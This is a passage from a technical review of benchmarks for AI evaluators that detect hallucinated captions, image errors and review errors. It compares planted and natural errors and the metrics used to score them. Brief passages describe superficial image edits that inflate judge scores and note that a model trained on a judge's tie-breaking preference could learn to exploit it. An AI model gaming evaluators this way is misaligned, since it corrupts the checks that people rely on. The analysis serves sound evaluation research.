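For images, violations of physics and common sense were the hardest errors to catch, both in single images and in pairs. Khan and colleagues suggest that catching them requires deeper reasoning. Incoherent scenes, such as a half-finished room, were the easiest to catch. Errors in written text became unusually hard to catch when evaluators had a reference image, even though it showed the correct wording. One edit changes "WILDERNESS EXPLORER" on a jacket to "WILDLIFE EXPLORER". The two images match almost everywhere else, which may lead an evaluator to give full marks.

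### More reasoning, and errors the evaluator named

Khan and colleagues reran their best prompts at low, medium and high reasoning settings. More reasoning helped the evaluator score single text outputs, but the medium setting worked best for single images. High reasoning generally made the results worse when the evaluator chose between two outputs. The main results use the high setting, so they may slightly understate how well these models can compare outputs.

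Evaluators also had to explain their verdicts. Khan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the Gemini evaluator's explanations and decide whether they identified any mistake. Counting those mistakes as detected raised the detection rate only slightly. The gain was larger for single outputs, where the evaluator more often mentioned an error without changing its score. The five-point scale may be partly why, since one wrong fruit in an otherwise good answer may not seem serious enough to deduct a whole point.

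This check counts an explanation even if it is about something other than the planted error. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI assistants for visually impaired people, is stricter. It plants one or two known failures in an answer and requires the judge to name the type of each, so a judge that lowers its score for the wrong reason would fail.

### A changed score is not yet a detection

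When an evaluator scores one output at a time, Khan and colleagues count an error as missed only if the altered output gets the same score as the gold one. They say the score should fall, but they count any change, even a rise, as a detection.

On this measure, a program that assigned random grades from 1 to 5 would "miss" only 20% of the errors, because it would give both outputs the same grade 20% of the time. None of the four models missed that few when scoring single outputs, whatever the prompt.

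The harmless edits show how often scores change when no error has been planted. With the plain prompt, Gemini's score changed for 67.7% of the errors in text, but also for 56.6% of the harmless edits. The table gives the difference between these two rates for each model with two prompts.

| | Text, plain prompt | Text, axes | Images, plain prompt | Images, axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7 − 56.6 = 11.1 | 72.2 − 64.0 = 8.2 | 53.8 − 45.3 = 8.5 | 67.0 − 56.7 = 10.3 |
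| GPT-5.4 | 55.9 − 52.2 = 3.7 | 71.8 − 71.6 = 0.2 | 46.4 − 37.3 = 9.1 | 66.0 − 57.0 = 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4 − 56.9 = 1.5 | 75.4 − 73.7 = 1.7 | 46.9 − 36.0 = 10.9 | 57.8 − 48.8 = 9.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 59.4 − 50.0 = 9.4 | 66.7 − 57.5 = 9.2 | 45.2 − 31.7 = 13.5 | 53.5 − 39.8 = 13.7 |

With this many items, the margin of error on each gap is about five percentage points, so the gaps for GPT-5.4 and Claude on text are too small to distinguish from zero.

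Evaluators missed more errors in images than in text, but with the plain prompt the average gap was larger for images (10.5 points) than for text (6.4 points). Their scores for images changed less often, whether or not the edit was harmful.

Asking for scores on several axes looks less useful too. Khan and colleagues count an error as missed only if the scores on all the relevant axes stay the same, so each extra axis adds another chance for a score to change. If each of four axes had an independent 15% chance of changing for no good reason, at least one would change 48% of the time. When GPT-5.4 was asked to score on several axes, the share of errors in text that changed its scores rose by 16 percentage points, but the share of harmless edits that did so rose by 19 points.

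A rough way to correct for accidental score changes is to assume they are as likely after an error as after a harmless edit. If *c* is the share of errors that change the score and *h* is the share of harmless edits that do, the estimated detection rate is (*c* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). For text with the plain prompt, this gives about 26% for Gemini and 3% for Claude.

These estimates could be too low because they ignore the direction of the change. Suppose Gemini lowered its score for 60% of the errors and raised it for 7.7%, but harmless edits moved it up and down equally often, 28.3% each way. The gap in lowered scores would then be almost 32 points instead of 11. But if most gold outputs already had the top grade, their scores could only fall, and most changes after harmless edits would be false alarms. Counting rises and falls separately would settle this, and other researchers could do so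 with the public dataset.

### Judges that are steady and judges that notice

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 multimodal judges with measures that take direction into account. For changes that should lower the score, they calculate how much of the possible fall occurred. If *y* is the original score and *ŷ* the new one, each item contributes:

max(*y* − *ŷ*, 0) / (*y* − 1)

For sensitivity, a fall from 9 to 5 on the ten-point scale counts as 4/8 = 0.5, and a rise counts as zero. Stability is measured separately, on harmless changes, and is 1 if the score never moves. A judge that gave every answer an 8 would have perfect stability but no sensitivity.

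One test swaps the image for an unrelated one, which should make almost any answer wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.959 for sensitivity and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.955, but GPT-5.1 scored only 0.296. GPT-5.1 was about as stable as the others under harmless changes to the image, at 0.867, so its stability was weak evidence that it was checking the image.

Even a measure that counts only score drops needs a comparison with harmless edits, because random variation lowers some scores. When Lee and colleagues ran each judge three times, Gemini 3 Pro's scores had a between-run variance of 0.6, or a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. A designer could estimate this variation by having the evaluator grade the same gold output twice.

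Lee and colleagues found that reasoning improved the combined result for every model they tested both with and without it, except Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared reasoning with none, while Khan and colleagues compared different amounts, so some reasoning may help even if the maximum amount doesn't.

### Harmless edits that move scores

The harmless edits in FOCUS are an imperfect control. Gemini generated each one as a planted error, but reviewers later decided that the change shouldn't affect the score. Some probably contain slight faults that an attentive evaluator could reasonably penalise.

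In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) designed their edits to be harmless. They took pictures with one main object and simple captions such as "There is a dog", then flipped the picture, rotated it slightly or moved the object. Three people checked each of 480 pairs, some with reworded captions. In 96.6% of the pairs, a majority judged the two versions equally good.

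Turning the picture upside down still raised scores by 6% to 8% across five evaluators, including CLIPScore and a language-model judge. Moving the object from the top left to the bottom right raised them by 7% to 9%. When two captioners' average scores differed by only 0.7%, such edits could reverse the captioners' ranking in up to about 37% of cases.

Some edits raise the score of an image that matches its prompt badly. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, planted mismatches by changing details of a prompt before generating an image, for example turning three flamingos into four. They then altered the images without improving the match. Drawing boxes around the objects in indoor scenes raised the average score GPT-4o gave from 1.14 to 2.05, and writing the prompt across the image raised it to 1.64. The boxes had a smaller effect on GPT-4.1, raising its average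 score from 1.78 to 2.01.

Telling the judge to ignore superficial changes made little difference. With GPT-4.1-mini, a black border raised scores by 10.4% under the standard prompt and 10.1% with that instruction. A planted error that also made an image brighter or its objects more prominent could therefore raise the score, and FOCUS would count the increase as a detection.

### Choosing between equally good outputs

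When an evaluator chooses between two outputs, FOCUS counts a detection only if it picks only the gold output. A random choice would miss at least half of the errors, and the four models missed far fewer.

The evaluators do poorly on harmless edits, where the right answer is usually a tie. With the plain prompt, only 13% to 18% of the harmless text edits and 20% to 35% of the harmless image edits left the verdict unchanged. Khan and colleagues attribute this to evaluators' tendency to prefer one output when forced to choose, but the prompts explicitly allowed a tie.

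Khan and colleagues don't say how they count verdicts on harmless edits. If an unaffected verdict means a tie, the evaluators named a winner in 82% to 87% of the text pairs. If the counting rule was the same as for real errors, the evaluators picked the original in 82% to 87% of pairs. Claude would then have preferred the original in 87.2% of pairs with a harmless edit, but in only 77.2% of pairs with a real error. An evaluator with no reason to prefer either version should pick the original about half the time, so such a strong preference would suggest that something in the edited text revealed which version had been edited.

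Scoring against a reference has a similar fault. Here FOCUS counts an error as missed only if the altered output gets full marks, so an evaluator that never gave full marks would be counted as missing nothing. On text, each of the four evaluators gave less than full marks to between 74% and 83% of the harmless edits.

This also complicates an experiment in which Khan and colleagues replaced the reference with a different correct one. For images, Gemini's miss rate fell from 21.7% to 16.5% and Qwen's from 27.8% to 17.3%, which they interpret as a benefit of more varied references. But the models were asked to judge how closely the image matches the reference, so a different-looking reference should make full marks rarer even for flawless images. To show whether detection improved, the experiment would need to include harmless edits for comparison.

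An evaluator's habit of picking a winner between tied answers matters most when its choice becomes a training reward, because a model could learn to produce whatever breaks the tie. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested text-only judges by adding irrelevant features that the judges favored. This reversed about 35% of choices between two answers, but only 9% of the preferences implied by scoring each answer separately.

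### Without a clean copy

The two outputs in a FOCUS pair are nearly identical, so an evaluator can focus on where they differ. Someone comparing the two fruit answers needs to check only whether the berries are strawberries or raspberries. With a single answer, they would have to check every fruit, every count and every position. This probably explains much of why evaluators do better when choosing between two outputs.

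Someone filtering captions for training data has one caption per image and no error-free version to compare it with. They could get another from a second captioner, but the two captions would differ in many harmless ways, and both might contain errors. If both mentioned a handbag that isn't in the image, comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether evaluators favour an incorrect image when it shows something more typical. In one example, the prompt asks for an animal by a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach, while the incorrect one shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. GPT-5 scored the correct image higher in only 51% to 56% of pairs, depending on the subject. A majority of human raters chose the correct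 image in 82% to 91% of pairs.

GPT-5 scored each image separately and ties counted as failures, so its result isn't directly comparable with results on the FOCUS pairs. It still shows that an evaluator can struggle to give a planted error more weight than other differences between two images, even when people usually can.

Comparison still has advantages when neither output is a corrupted copy of the other. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of ordinary model outputs for which people had already chosen the better one. When Qwen3-VL 8B compared two edited images instead of scoring them separately, its agreement with people on one benchmark rose from 58.3% to 83.7%. For images generated from text, agreement rose from 49.1% to 60.5%. The model's choices were also more consistent over five runs. People's preferences depend on more than errors, though, so these figures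 show that comparison helps judges rank outputs, but they don't measure how many false statements judges catch.

### Does Gemini have an advantage?

Gemini missed the fewest errors in most settings, and Gemini models also made the gold outputs and planted the errors. On text, with the plain prompt for choosing between two outputs, Gemini missed 13.1% of errors and Qwen missed 14.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Gemini's lead was larger on images with axes, where it missed 17.7% and the others missed 23.6% to 25.9%.

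A general preference for Gemini's style can't explain this, because Gemini models produced both outputs in each pair. Gemini might instead recognise and prefer its own original wording. In that case, it should have called harmless text edits ties less often than the other evaluators, but it did so for 14.6% of them, compared with 12.8% for Claude, 14.0% for Qwen and 18.3% for GPT-5.4. It could still benefit when an altered answer contradicts its existing interpretation of the image.

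Gemini models also did well in Lee and colleagues' study, where most of the answers came from other companies' models. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for the highest combined score, 0.869, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.858. That test wasn't fully independent either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions. Still, Gemini's lead on FOCUS probably reflects at least some real skill at judging images.

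## Whether scores on planted errors predict detection of natural ones

People who choose an evaluator by its score on planted errors will then use it to find a real captioner's mistakes. Researchers can test whether the score predicts detection of these natural errors by running the same evaluators on both kinds. For captions, the best data come from HalDec-Bench and the benchmark it builds on.

### Captions labelled by hand

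For *AlignBench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) collected 89,473 sentences from six captioners and two image generators and had people mark each as correct or incorrect. They call the captions synthetic because models wrote them, but nobody planted errors. HalDec-Bench extends the dataset to about 104,000 sentences, of which 16,800 are wrong, and adds newer captioners such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro.

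The photographs come from COCO and CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images. To get a varied sample, the researchers sorted the images into 50 clusters and took 40 from each. Several workers labelled the sentences, and the researchers themselves checked any sentence that one trusted worker or any two workers marked as wrong. They later re-examined 539 labels and agreed with 97% of them.

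Saito and colleagues also ran four of their evaluators on older benchmarks. The table shows AUROC on natural errors from five captioners and on two benchmarks with planted errors, FOIL (one swapped noun) and SugarCrepe (false captions written by ChatGPT). MHalDetect is an earlier hand-labelled dataset of captions from a single older model.

| Evaluator | FOIL (planted) | SugarCrepe (planted) | MHalDetect (natural) | ShareGPT (natural) | CogVLM (natural) | Llama-4 (natural) | GPT-4o (natural) |
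|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.6% | 92.4% | 85.4% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 90.3% | 89.4% | 82.8% | 80.8% | 77.2% | 59.9% | 67.8% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 91.8% | 87.6% | 81.7% | 67.6% | 66.4% | 60.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 89.6% | 84.9% | 83.0% | 73.6% | 69.0% | 66.0% | 66.1% |

GPT-5-mini scores above 92% on both sets of planted errors, but only 69.7% to 81.5% on the four captioners from HalDec-Bench, whose errors are natural. Whether errors are planted or natural probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the model's scores also vary between sets of natural errors. It scores 85.4% on MHalDetect, where the errors are also natural. That is 15.7 points higher than its score on GPT-4o's captions, while its score on the planted errors in FOIL is 24.9 points higher.

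### Why some natural errors are harder than others

Much of the difference comes from the captioner. Stronger captioners make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining mistakes tend to be subtle. GPT-5-mini's AUROC is between 80% and 82% on captions from four older captioners, but 64.1% on those from GPT-5 and 55.1% on those from Gemini-3-Pro. Adding these two captioners to the six from AlignBench lowers GPT-5-mini's average from 78.0% to 73.4%.

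Similarly, GPT-5-mini scores 83.8% on mismatches between prompts and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only about 65% to 66% when the images come from four newer generators.

A captioner's error rate is a poor predictor of how hard its errors are to catch. People found errors in 8.5% of CogVLM's sentences and 8.2% of GPT-4o's, yet GPT-5-mini's AUROC is 11 points lower on GPT-4o's sentences than on CogVLM's.

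Sentence length may explain some of the gap between planted and natural errors. Sentences in HalDec-Bench average 17.8 words, compared with 11.8 in FOIL and 11.1 in SugarCrepe, and longer sentences usually have more details to check. But length doesn't explain the differences between captioners. GPT-4o's sentences are shorter than MHalDetect's, averaging 14.7 words against 18.0, but are much harder to judge.

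Planted and natural errors also differ in type. FOIL contains only swapped nouns, whereas captioners often get attributes such as colour and texture wrong. FOIL also has no wrong numbers or wrong directions (such as a person who faces left in the caption and right in the photograph), which evaluators were worst at noticing in HalDec-Bench.

Wrong labels can also lower a score, and how much depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose an evaluator's true AUROC on GPT-5's captions is 90%, and 3% of all the labels are wrong. People marked 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences as false. If every mistake were a true sentence marked as false, 3 of every 6.5 "false" sentences, or 46%, would actually be true. The evaluator could do no better than chance at separating these from other true sentences, so its measured AUROC would be 0.54 × 90% + 0.46 × 50% ≈ 72%. If every mistake were instead a false sentence that people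 had overlooked, the measured AUROC would be about 89%. Overlooked errors seem more likely here, since the researchers checked the sentences marked as false more carefully.

### Whether the ranking carries over

Only the evaluators' ranking matters when choosing between them. GPT-5-mini comes first in every column of the table, so either planted benchmark would have been enough to pick the best of the four.

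The order of the other three evaluators changes. Gemma-3 is second on FOIL, ahead of Llama-4 and Qwen-2.5, but last when scores are averaged over the four captioners from HalDec-Bench, with 63.9% against 71.4% for Llama-4 and 68.7% for Qwen-2.5. Four of the six pairs of evaluators are in the same order on FOIL as in these averages, where random ordering would match three on average.

SugarCrepe appears to get five of the six right, but one of its scores is doubtful. AlignBench reports the same SugarCrepe score for the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen-2.5, and the same ARO score for both, although the two models differ by at least four points on every other older benchmark. Someone may have copied the numbers from one row to the other.

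Four evaluators are too few to measure how well rankings on planted errors generally carry over to natural ones, but Gemma-3's results show that an evaluator can score higher than another on planted errors and much lower on natural ones. The evaluators' scores also span only 5 points on FOIL, compared with an average of 12 across the four captioners, so a small advantage on FOIL means little.

### Plausible sentences and early sentences

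Saito and colleagues used random images to measure Llama-4's bias towards plausible falsehoods, but the bias also appeared when they supplied the right image. They suggest that captioners hallucinate when they make too little use of the image and generate the words that usually come next in such a description. An evaluator built on a similar language model would also assign those words a high probability.

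Planted errors may lack this advantage. Relying on plausibility even helps an evaluator on ARO, and on SugarCrepe it neither helps nor hurts.

FOIL's designers kept the altered captions to which a captioning model, Neuraltalk, assigned the highest probability. Neuraltalk was far weaker than today's models, so an error it rated as probable may be easy for GPT-5-mini to catch. A designer could instead use a current model and keep only the planted sentences that it rates as more probable than the originals.

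Evaluators also tend to give higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether they are true or false. GPT-4o and Llama-4 both did this, even though they were shown one sentence at a time without its position. This is probably because captions usually open with a general summary of the scene, and such summaries are common in training data. First sentences contain the fewest errors, so the higher scores are partly justified, but they make a false summary harder to catch.

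FOIL and SugarCrepe can't reveal this bias because each of their captions is a single sentence. A designer could measure it by planting the same kinds of error at different positions in longer captions. To imitate captioners, the designer would put most of the errors in the second to fourth sentences, where natural errors are most common.

### Evaluators that check their own captions

Evaluators do worse on captions they generated themselves, which Saito and colleagues call self-preference. GPT-4o's AUROC averages 65.9% across eight captioners but is only 58.2% on its own captions. Qwen-2.5 (32B), which has almost the same average, scores 66.1% on GPT-4o's captions.

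GPT-4o has trouble separating its own true sentences from its own false ones. It scores its own false sentences higher than Llama-4's false ones, and not much lower than its own true ones. This would happen if it misread a photograph when writing the caption and misread it the same way when checking. A general bias towards its own style would not change the AUROC, which compares true and false sentences from the same captioner. If GPT-4o added ten points to every sentence it had written, their order would stay the same.

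Gemini-3-Pro seems to be an extreme case. It has the highest average of any evaluator, 79.8%, but scores 54.2% on its own captions, barely better than guessing. But no evaluator scores above 62.2% on those captions. The next table compares four strong evaluators on Gemini-3-Pro's captions and on those of four older captioners (ShareGPT, LLaVA, Qwen-2 and CogVLM).

| Evaluator | Average on four older captioners | Gemini-3-Pro's captions | Drop |
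|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 86.3% | 54.2% | 32.1 points |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 60.4% | 25.2 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.3% | 55.1% | 26.2 points |
| Llama-4 (400B) | 80.6% | 53.0% | 27.6 points |

Gemini-3-Pro's score drops by 32 points, but the other three drop by 25 to 28 points on captions they didn't write. Most of Gemini-3-Pro's drop therefore comes from the difficulty of the captions, and self-preference accounts for perhaps five to seven points. Even that estimate is uncertain, because people marked only about 190 of Gemini-3-Pro's sentences as false, which gives each score in that column a margin of error of about four points.

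The reason the captions are so hard is also unclear. The errors may be very subtle, or some of the sentences marked as false may be true. A 3% rate of wrong labels could not explain scores this low by itself, but the check of 539 labels covered many captioners, so the rate for this one could be higher.

Self-preference usually doesn't lower an evaluator's score on planted errors, because someone else chose the errors. A model that filters its own captions is therefore likely to catch fewer errors than that score suggests. Pairing it with a different model may help. When Saito and colleagues averaged the scores of Llama-4 (109B) and GPT-5-mini, AUROC on Llama-4's captions was 72.3%, compared with 59.9% for Llama-4 alone and 73.0% for GPT-5-mini alone.

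### A transfer test on peer reviews

The comparisons so far involve different images, captioners and sentence styles. Some text studies test this more directly, but they don't show whether the same would happen with images.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in human-written reviews of machine-learning papers. Their benchmark draws on 12,000 papers and 38,063 reviews. A language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote single sentences to introduce one of 205 kinds of error, such as a wrong publication year or an exaggerated claim about a result. The model then compared each new sentence with the original and discarded those with the same meaning. It didn't check the new sentences against the paper, so some of the planted errors may be true statements.

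The researchers used these planted errors to train detectors, then tested them on real reviews. Two experts read 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference, alongside the papers. Without seeing any detector's output, they identified 20 that contained hallucinations, which were natural errors, though made by people.

The table counts whole reviews. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that really contain an error.

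| Detector | Errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 of 20 | 252 of 1,141 (22.1%) | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 of 20 | 337 of 1,141 (29.5%) | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 of 20 | 376 of 1,141 (33.0%) | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 of 20 | 3 of 1,141 (0.3%) | 85.0% |

The trained detector found all 20 known errors, but that is a small sample. A detector that catches only 83% of such errors would still find all 20 about one time in 40. The untrained version of the same model found 19, so training helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

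Because precision is low, someone who followed up every flag would read 272 reviews to find 20 errors, still far fewer than all 1,161. Lin and colleagues suggest using the detector as a first screen, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training, missed three errors but raised only three false alarms.

Some of the 252 false alarms may be real errors that the experts overlooked, but a separate check suggests that this is uncommon. The researchers ran a trained detector on 13,803 real reviews, and experts examined 200 of the cases it flagged. Only 11, or 5.5%, were real hallucinations. Some of the false alarms occurred where a reviewer had accurately quoted an exaggerated claim in the paper.

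### How the frequency of errors affects precision

The same detector found 85% of the altered reviews in a test on NeurIPS reviews with planted errors, with a precision of 87%. Roughly half of the test reviews were altered, so its false alarm rate must have been about 13%. On real reviews, it found all the errors and had a false alarm rate of 22%. Those changes are much too small to explain why precision fell from 87% to 7%.

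Most of the fall comes from how rare the errors are. If a share *π* of items contain an error, and the detector has a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, then:

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

About half of the planted test reviews contained an error, but only 1.7% of the real ones did. Even if the detection and false alarm rates from the planted test had held on the real reviews, precision would have been only about 10%.

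Captions have the same problem. The next table uses the invented evaluator from the introduction, which catches 70% of errors and flags 10% of correct items.

| Where the items come from | Share with an error | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark with one altered copy per original | 50% | 88% |
| ShareGPT's sentences | 26.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5's sentences | 6.5% | 33% |
| The real peer reviews | 1.7% | 11% |

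This is probably optimistic for GPT-5's sentences, since their errors are also harder to detect. Precision on a benchmark with planted errors is therefore weak evidence of precision in use. A designer should report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, so that readers can calculate precision for the error frequency they expect. AUROC doesn't depend on error frequency, so the earlier comparisons between captioners avoid this problem.

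When errors are rare, small differences in the false alarm rate affect precision most. At an error frequency of 6.5%, raising the hypothetical evaluator's detection rate from 70% to 90% would increase its precision from 33% to 38%, while cutting its false alarm rate from 10% to 5% would increase it to 49%. A benchmark that measures false alarms on only a few dozen harmless edits can't reliably distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate.

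### Clean, planted and natural errors in one study

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors on clean outputs, planted errors and natural errors from the same source problems. The detectors check attempts to turn a word problem, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost, into equations and a program that solves them. In a typical hallucination, the equations allow at most two warehouses when the problem calls for exactly two.

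Experts prepared 484 correct solutions and made 1,266 altered copies, each with a single planted error. Thirteen language models also attempted the 484 problems, and the experts labelled all 6,292 attempts. The two detectors used the same underlying model. One examined each solution in a single pass, while the other, OptArgus, divided the work among several specialised agents.

| Test | Single pass | OptArgus |
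|---|---|---|
| Clean solutions with at least one false alarm | 51.7% | 14.7% |
| Planted errors whose broad category it named first | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Planted errors whose exact type it named first | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| F1 on natural outputs | 0.521 | 0.617 |

OptArgus did better on all three sets, so scores on the planted errors correctly predicted which detector would score higher on natural ones. But with only two detectors, a random guess would be right half the time. The measures also differ between the sets, so the table can't show how much detection declined.

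OptArgus's results on the clean solutions may explain more of its advantage than its results on the planted errors do. About two-thirds of the natural outputs were correct, so false alarms could lower F1 considerably. If each detector raised false alarms on the correct outputs as often as it did on the clean solutions, the F1 scores would imply that the single-pass detector caught about 72% of the faulty outputs and OptArgus about 58%. OptArgus would then be better overall but worse at catching natural errors, even though it identified more of the planted ones. These estimates are rough because model outputs may cause more or fewer false alarms than expert solutions.

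The mix of errors also differed between the planted and natural sets. Mistakes in the objective, such as minimising profit instead of maximising it, made up 21% of the planted errors but only 4% of the category labels on natural outputs. For mistakes in the variables, the shares were 28% and 46%. Weighting the categories can correct for this, but it doesn't help with errors the experts couldn't plant. They listed 83 types of error and found no clean way to insert 25 of them into the available solutions.

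The natural outputs are also an imperfect standard. Li and colleagues left out stronger models such as GPT-5.4 because those models would have made too few mistakes on these problems. One small model, Qwen3-4b, produced a fifth of all the faulty outputs. Evaluators that do well on this set may therefore struggle with a frontier model's subtler errors, just as evaluators that do well on ShareGPT's captions can struggle with GPT-5's.

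### Training and testing are different questions

HalluPeer's results show that training on planted errors can improve a detector, but they don't show that planted errors make a good test. In training, a model learns whatever separates the altered items from the originals, including artefacts. An evaluator that has never seen the data is less able to exploit them. The same dataset can therefore be a reasonable test for evaluators that weren't trained on it and still lead a model trained on it to rely on artefacts, as when CLIP learned to treat an added "not" as the sign of a false caption.

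Lin and colleagues checked for this by testing their detectors on errors written by two other models, Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Detection F1 never fell by more than about two points, so the detectors weren't relying on patterns peculiar to Qwen3-32B's writing. But in every version of the benchmark, a language model wrote the false sentences and people wrote the true ones, so a detector could still succeed partly by recognising machine-written text. Having the same model make harmless edits to the true sentences would have removed this clue.

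Training cut Qwen3-32B's false alarm rate by almost two-thirds on NeurIPS reviews with planted errors (from about 36% to 13%), but by a quarter on real reviews (from 29.5% to 22.1%). This suggests that some of the improvement was specific to planted errors.

The untrained model also did better on the real errors, finding 95% of the faulty real reviews but only 61% of those with planted errors. The planted errors may have been subtler, or the experts may have noticed only the more obvious real errors. Either way, planted errors are not always easier than natural ones, and a score on them can underestimate an evaluator.

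### Between planted and natural

In *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers build hallucination benchmarks for text, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that a score reflects both the detector and the benchmark. It depends on which items the benchmark contains, how its errors arose, what counts as an error, whether labels apply to words or whole answers, and which metric is used. They warn that performance on synthetic errors doesn't necessarily transfer to natural ones, but they don't test this.

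A change of metric could easily hide or exaggerate a real difference between planted and natural errors. Belikova and Rykov took 154 texts in which several people had marked the hallucinated words, and compared each person's marks with the combined marks of the others. The average score was 0.07 if the marks had to match exactly, 0.57 if overlapping characters earned partial credit, and 0.75 if a mark only had to fall inside the combined region.

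Belikova and Rykov also describe a middle category, which they call semi-natural, where the model makes the errors itself but the designer creates conditions that make them more likely. To build PsiloQA, for example, researchers asked models questions while withholding the text needed to answer them. Khayatan and colleagues similarly asked models about a nonexistent baseball cap.

A designer could do something similar for captions by giving a captioner a blurred photograph and checking its description against the sharp original. The false sentences would be in the captioner's own style and would probably be plausible. The designer would also find more of them per hour of checking. People would still have to label them, and guesses about blurred details would be more common than in ordinary captions.

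HalDec-Bench could also support a better-controlled comparison between planted and natural errors. It contains about 87,500 sentences that people marked as correct. A designer could plant errors in some of GPT-4o's correct sentences, matching the types, positions and sentence lengths of GPT-4o's natural errors, and have the same model paraphrase the rest as a control. The photographs, captioner and metric would then be the same for both kinds of error. If GPT-5-mini still scored much higher on the planted errors, captioner strength and sentence length could not explain the difference.

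## Whether planted patterns resemble those in real captions

Varma and colleagues chose every pattern in SymbalBench themselves. To see what Symbal detects in unaltered captions, they ran it on captions that four open models wrote for the photographs in COCO's 2017 validation split. They also ran it on 10,000 image-caption pairs from ShareGPT4V, a public collection of model-written captions that developers often use to train multimodal models.

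The table lists the nine reported patterns. The last column shows how many times as likely the false statement was when the image contained the visual feature.

| Captions | False statement | Visual feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Television | Desk | 13.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Handbag | Bus | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Chair | Television | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Television | Computer monitor | 22.2 |
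| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Text | Sign | 4.6 |
| AyaVision-8B | Vase | Couch | 17.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | White tablecloth | Table | 17.2 |
| ShareGPT4V | Printer | Computer monitor | 121 |
| ShareGPT4V | Black phone | Laptop | 48.5 |

Two of these pairs, the handbag with a bus and the chair with a television, are also planted in SymbalBench. Both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 produce captions with the false televisions, and Varma and colleagues conclude that making a model larger is not enough to remove such errors.

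Some of the ratios are high partly because of what the words mean. A captioner has little reason to mention a tablecloth unless there is a table. Most photographs without a monitor show streets, animals or meals, where a printer would be out of place, so the ratio of 121 may mainly show that captioners falsely mention printers in offices. Comparing offices with and without a monitor would be a better test of whether the monitor matters. The pattern with signs is different, because a model can misread a sign only if the image contains one, and Varma and colleagues think LLaVA-OneVision-7B struggles to read text.

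The largest ratios may also depend on very few captions. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 images show a monitor, and the captions mention a printer that isn't there for 25 of them and for 4 of the other 9,500. The ratio would be about 119, but two more such captions in the second group would reduce it to 79.

### Checking the patterns

Varma and colleagues checked each of Symbal's answers by comparing error rates with and without *v*. They used an object detector to identify which images showed *v*, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B to identify which captions contained the false *t*. Symbal uses the same Qwen model to judge sentences about photographs.

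This check is partly circular. If Qwen tends to miss small handbags in street scenes, it will reject true sentences about them. Symbal could then report a pattern that doesn't exist, and the check would confirm it because Qwen would repeat the same mistakes. Qwen could also share the captioner's bias toward reporting a handbag beside a bus. It would then accept false mentions of handbags, making a real pattern look weaker.

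To test Qwen's labels, a human reader checked whether LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for the 215 images with a bus mentioned a handbag that wasn't in the image. The reader agreed with Qwen on all but eight captions (96.3% agreement, Cohen's kappa of 0.86). Even if all eight were false alarms by Qwen, the ratio would fall only from 3.1 to about 2.4, assuming Qwen's labels for the other images were right.

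But the reader checked only images with a bus, and the ratio depends just as much on images without one. If Qwen missed half of the false handbags in the images without a bus, the true ratio would be about 1.6. The check also covers only one of the nine patterns, and none of those in ShareGPT4V.

The detector is probably a smaller problem. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used a similar detector to find objects that lead models to hallucinate other objects. People agreed with it on 89% of the COCO images it ranked as most likely to show a given object and 96% of those it ranked as least likely. These were the clearest cases, so it would do worse on the images in between. Still, if a detector's mistakes are unrelated to the captions, they mix the two groups of images and make the ratio too low.

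Counting can confirm a pattern that Symbal has reported, but it can't measure how many others Symbal missed. The nine patterns are also examples, so they don't show how often Symbal's answers fail the check. A designer could estimate the share of patterns Symbal misses by planting known ones in a real captioner's output, among the captioner's own mistakes, and counting how many Symbal finds.

### How strong real patterns are

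SymbalBench's weakest patterns have a Cramér's V, or association strength, of 0.3. The human check makes it possible to estimate V for the handbag pattern. Agreement of 96.3% and a kappa of 0.86 imply that chance agreement was (0.963 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) ≈ 0.736. If the reader and Qwen each flagged a share *p* of the captions, then:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² ≈ 0.736

This gives *p* ≈ 16%. (The other solution, 84%, is implausibly high.) About 34 of the 215 bus captions therefore mention a false handbag. Dividing 16% by 3.1 gives a rate of about 5% for the other 4,785 images, or roughly 242 captions. With these counts, V is only about 0.1.

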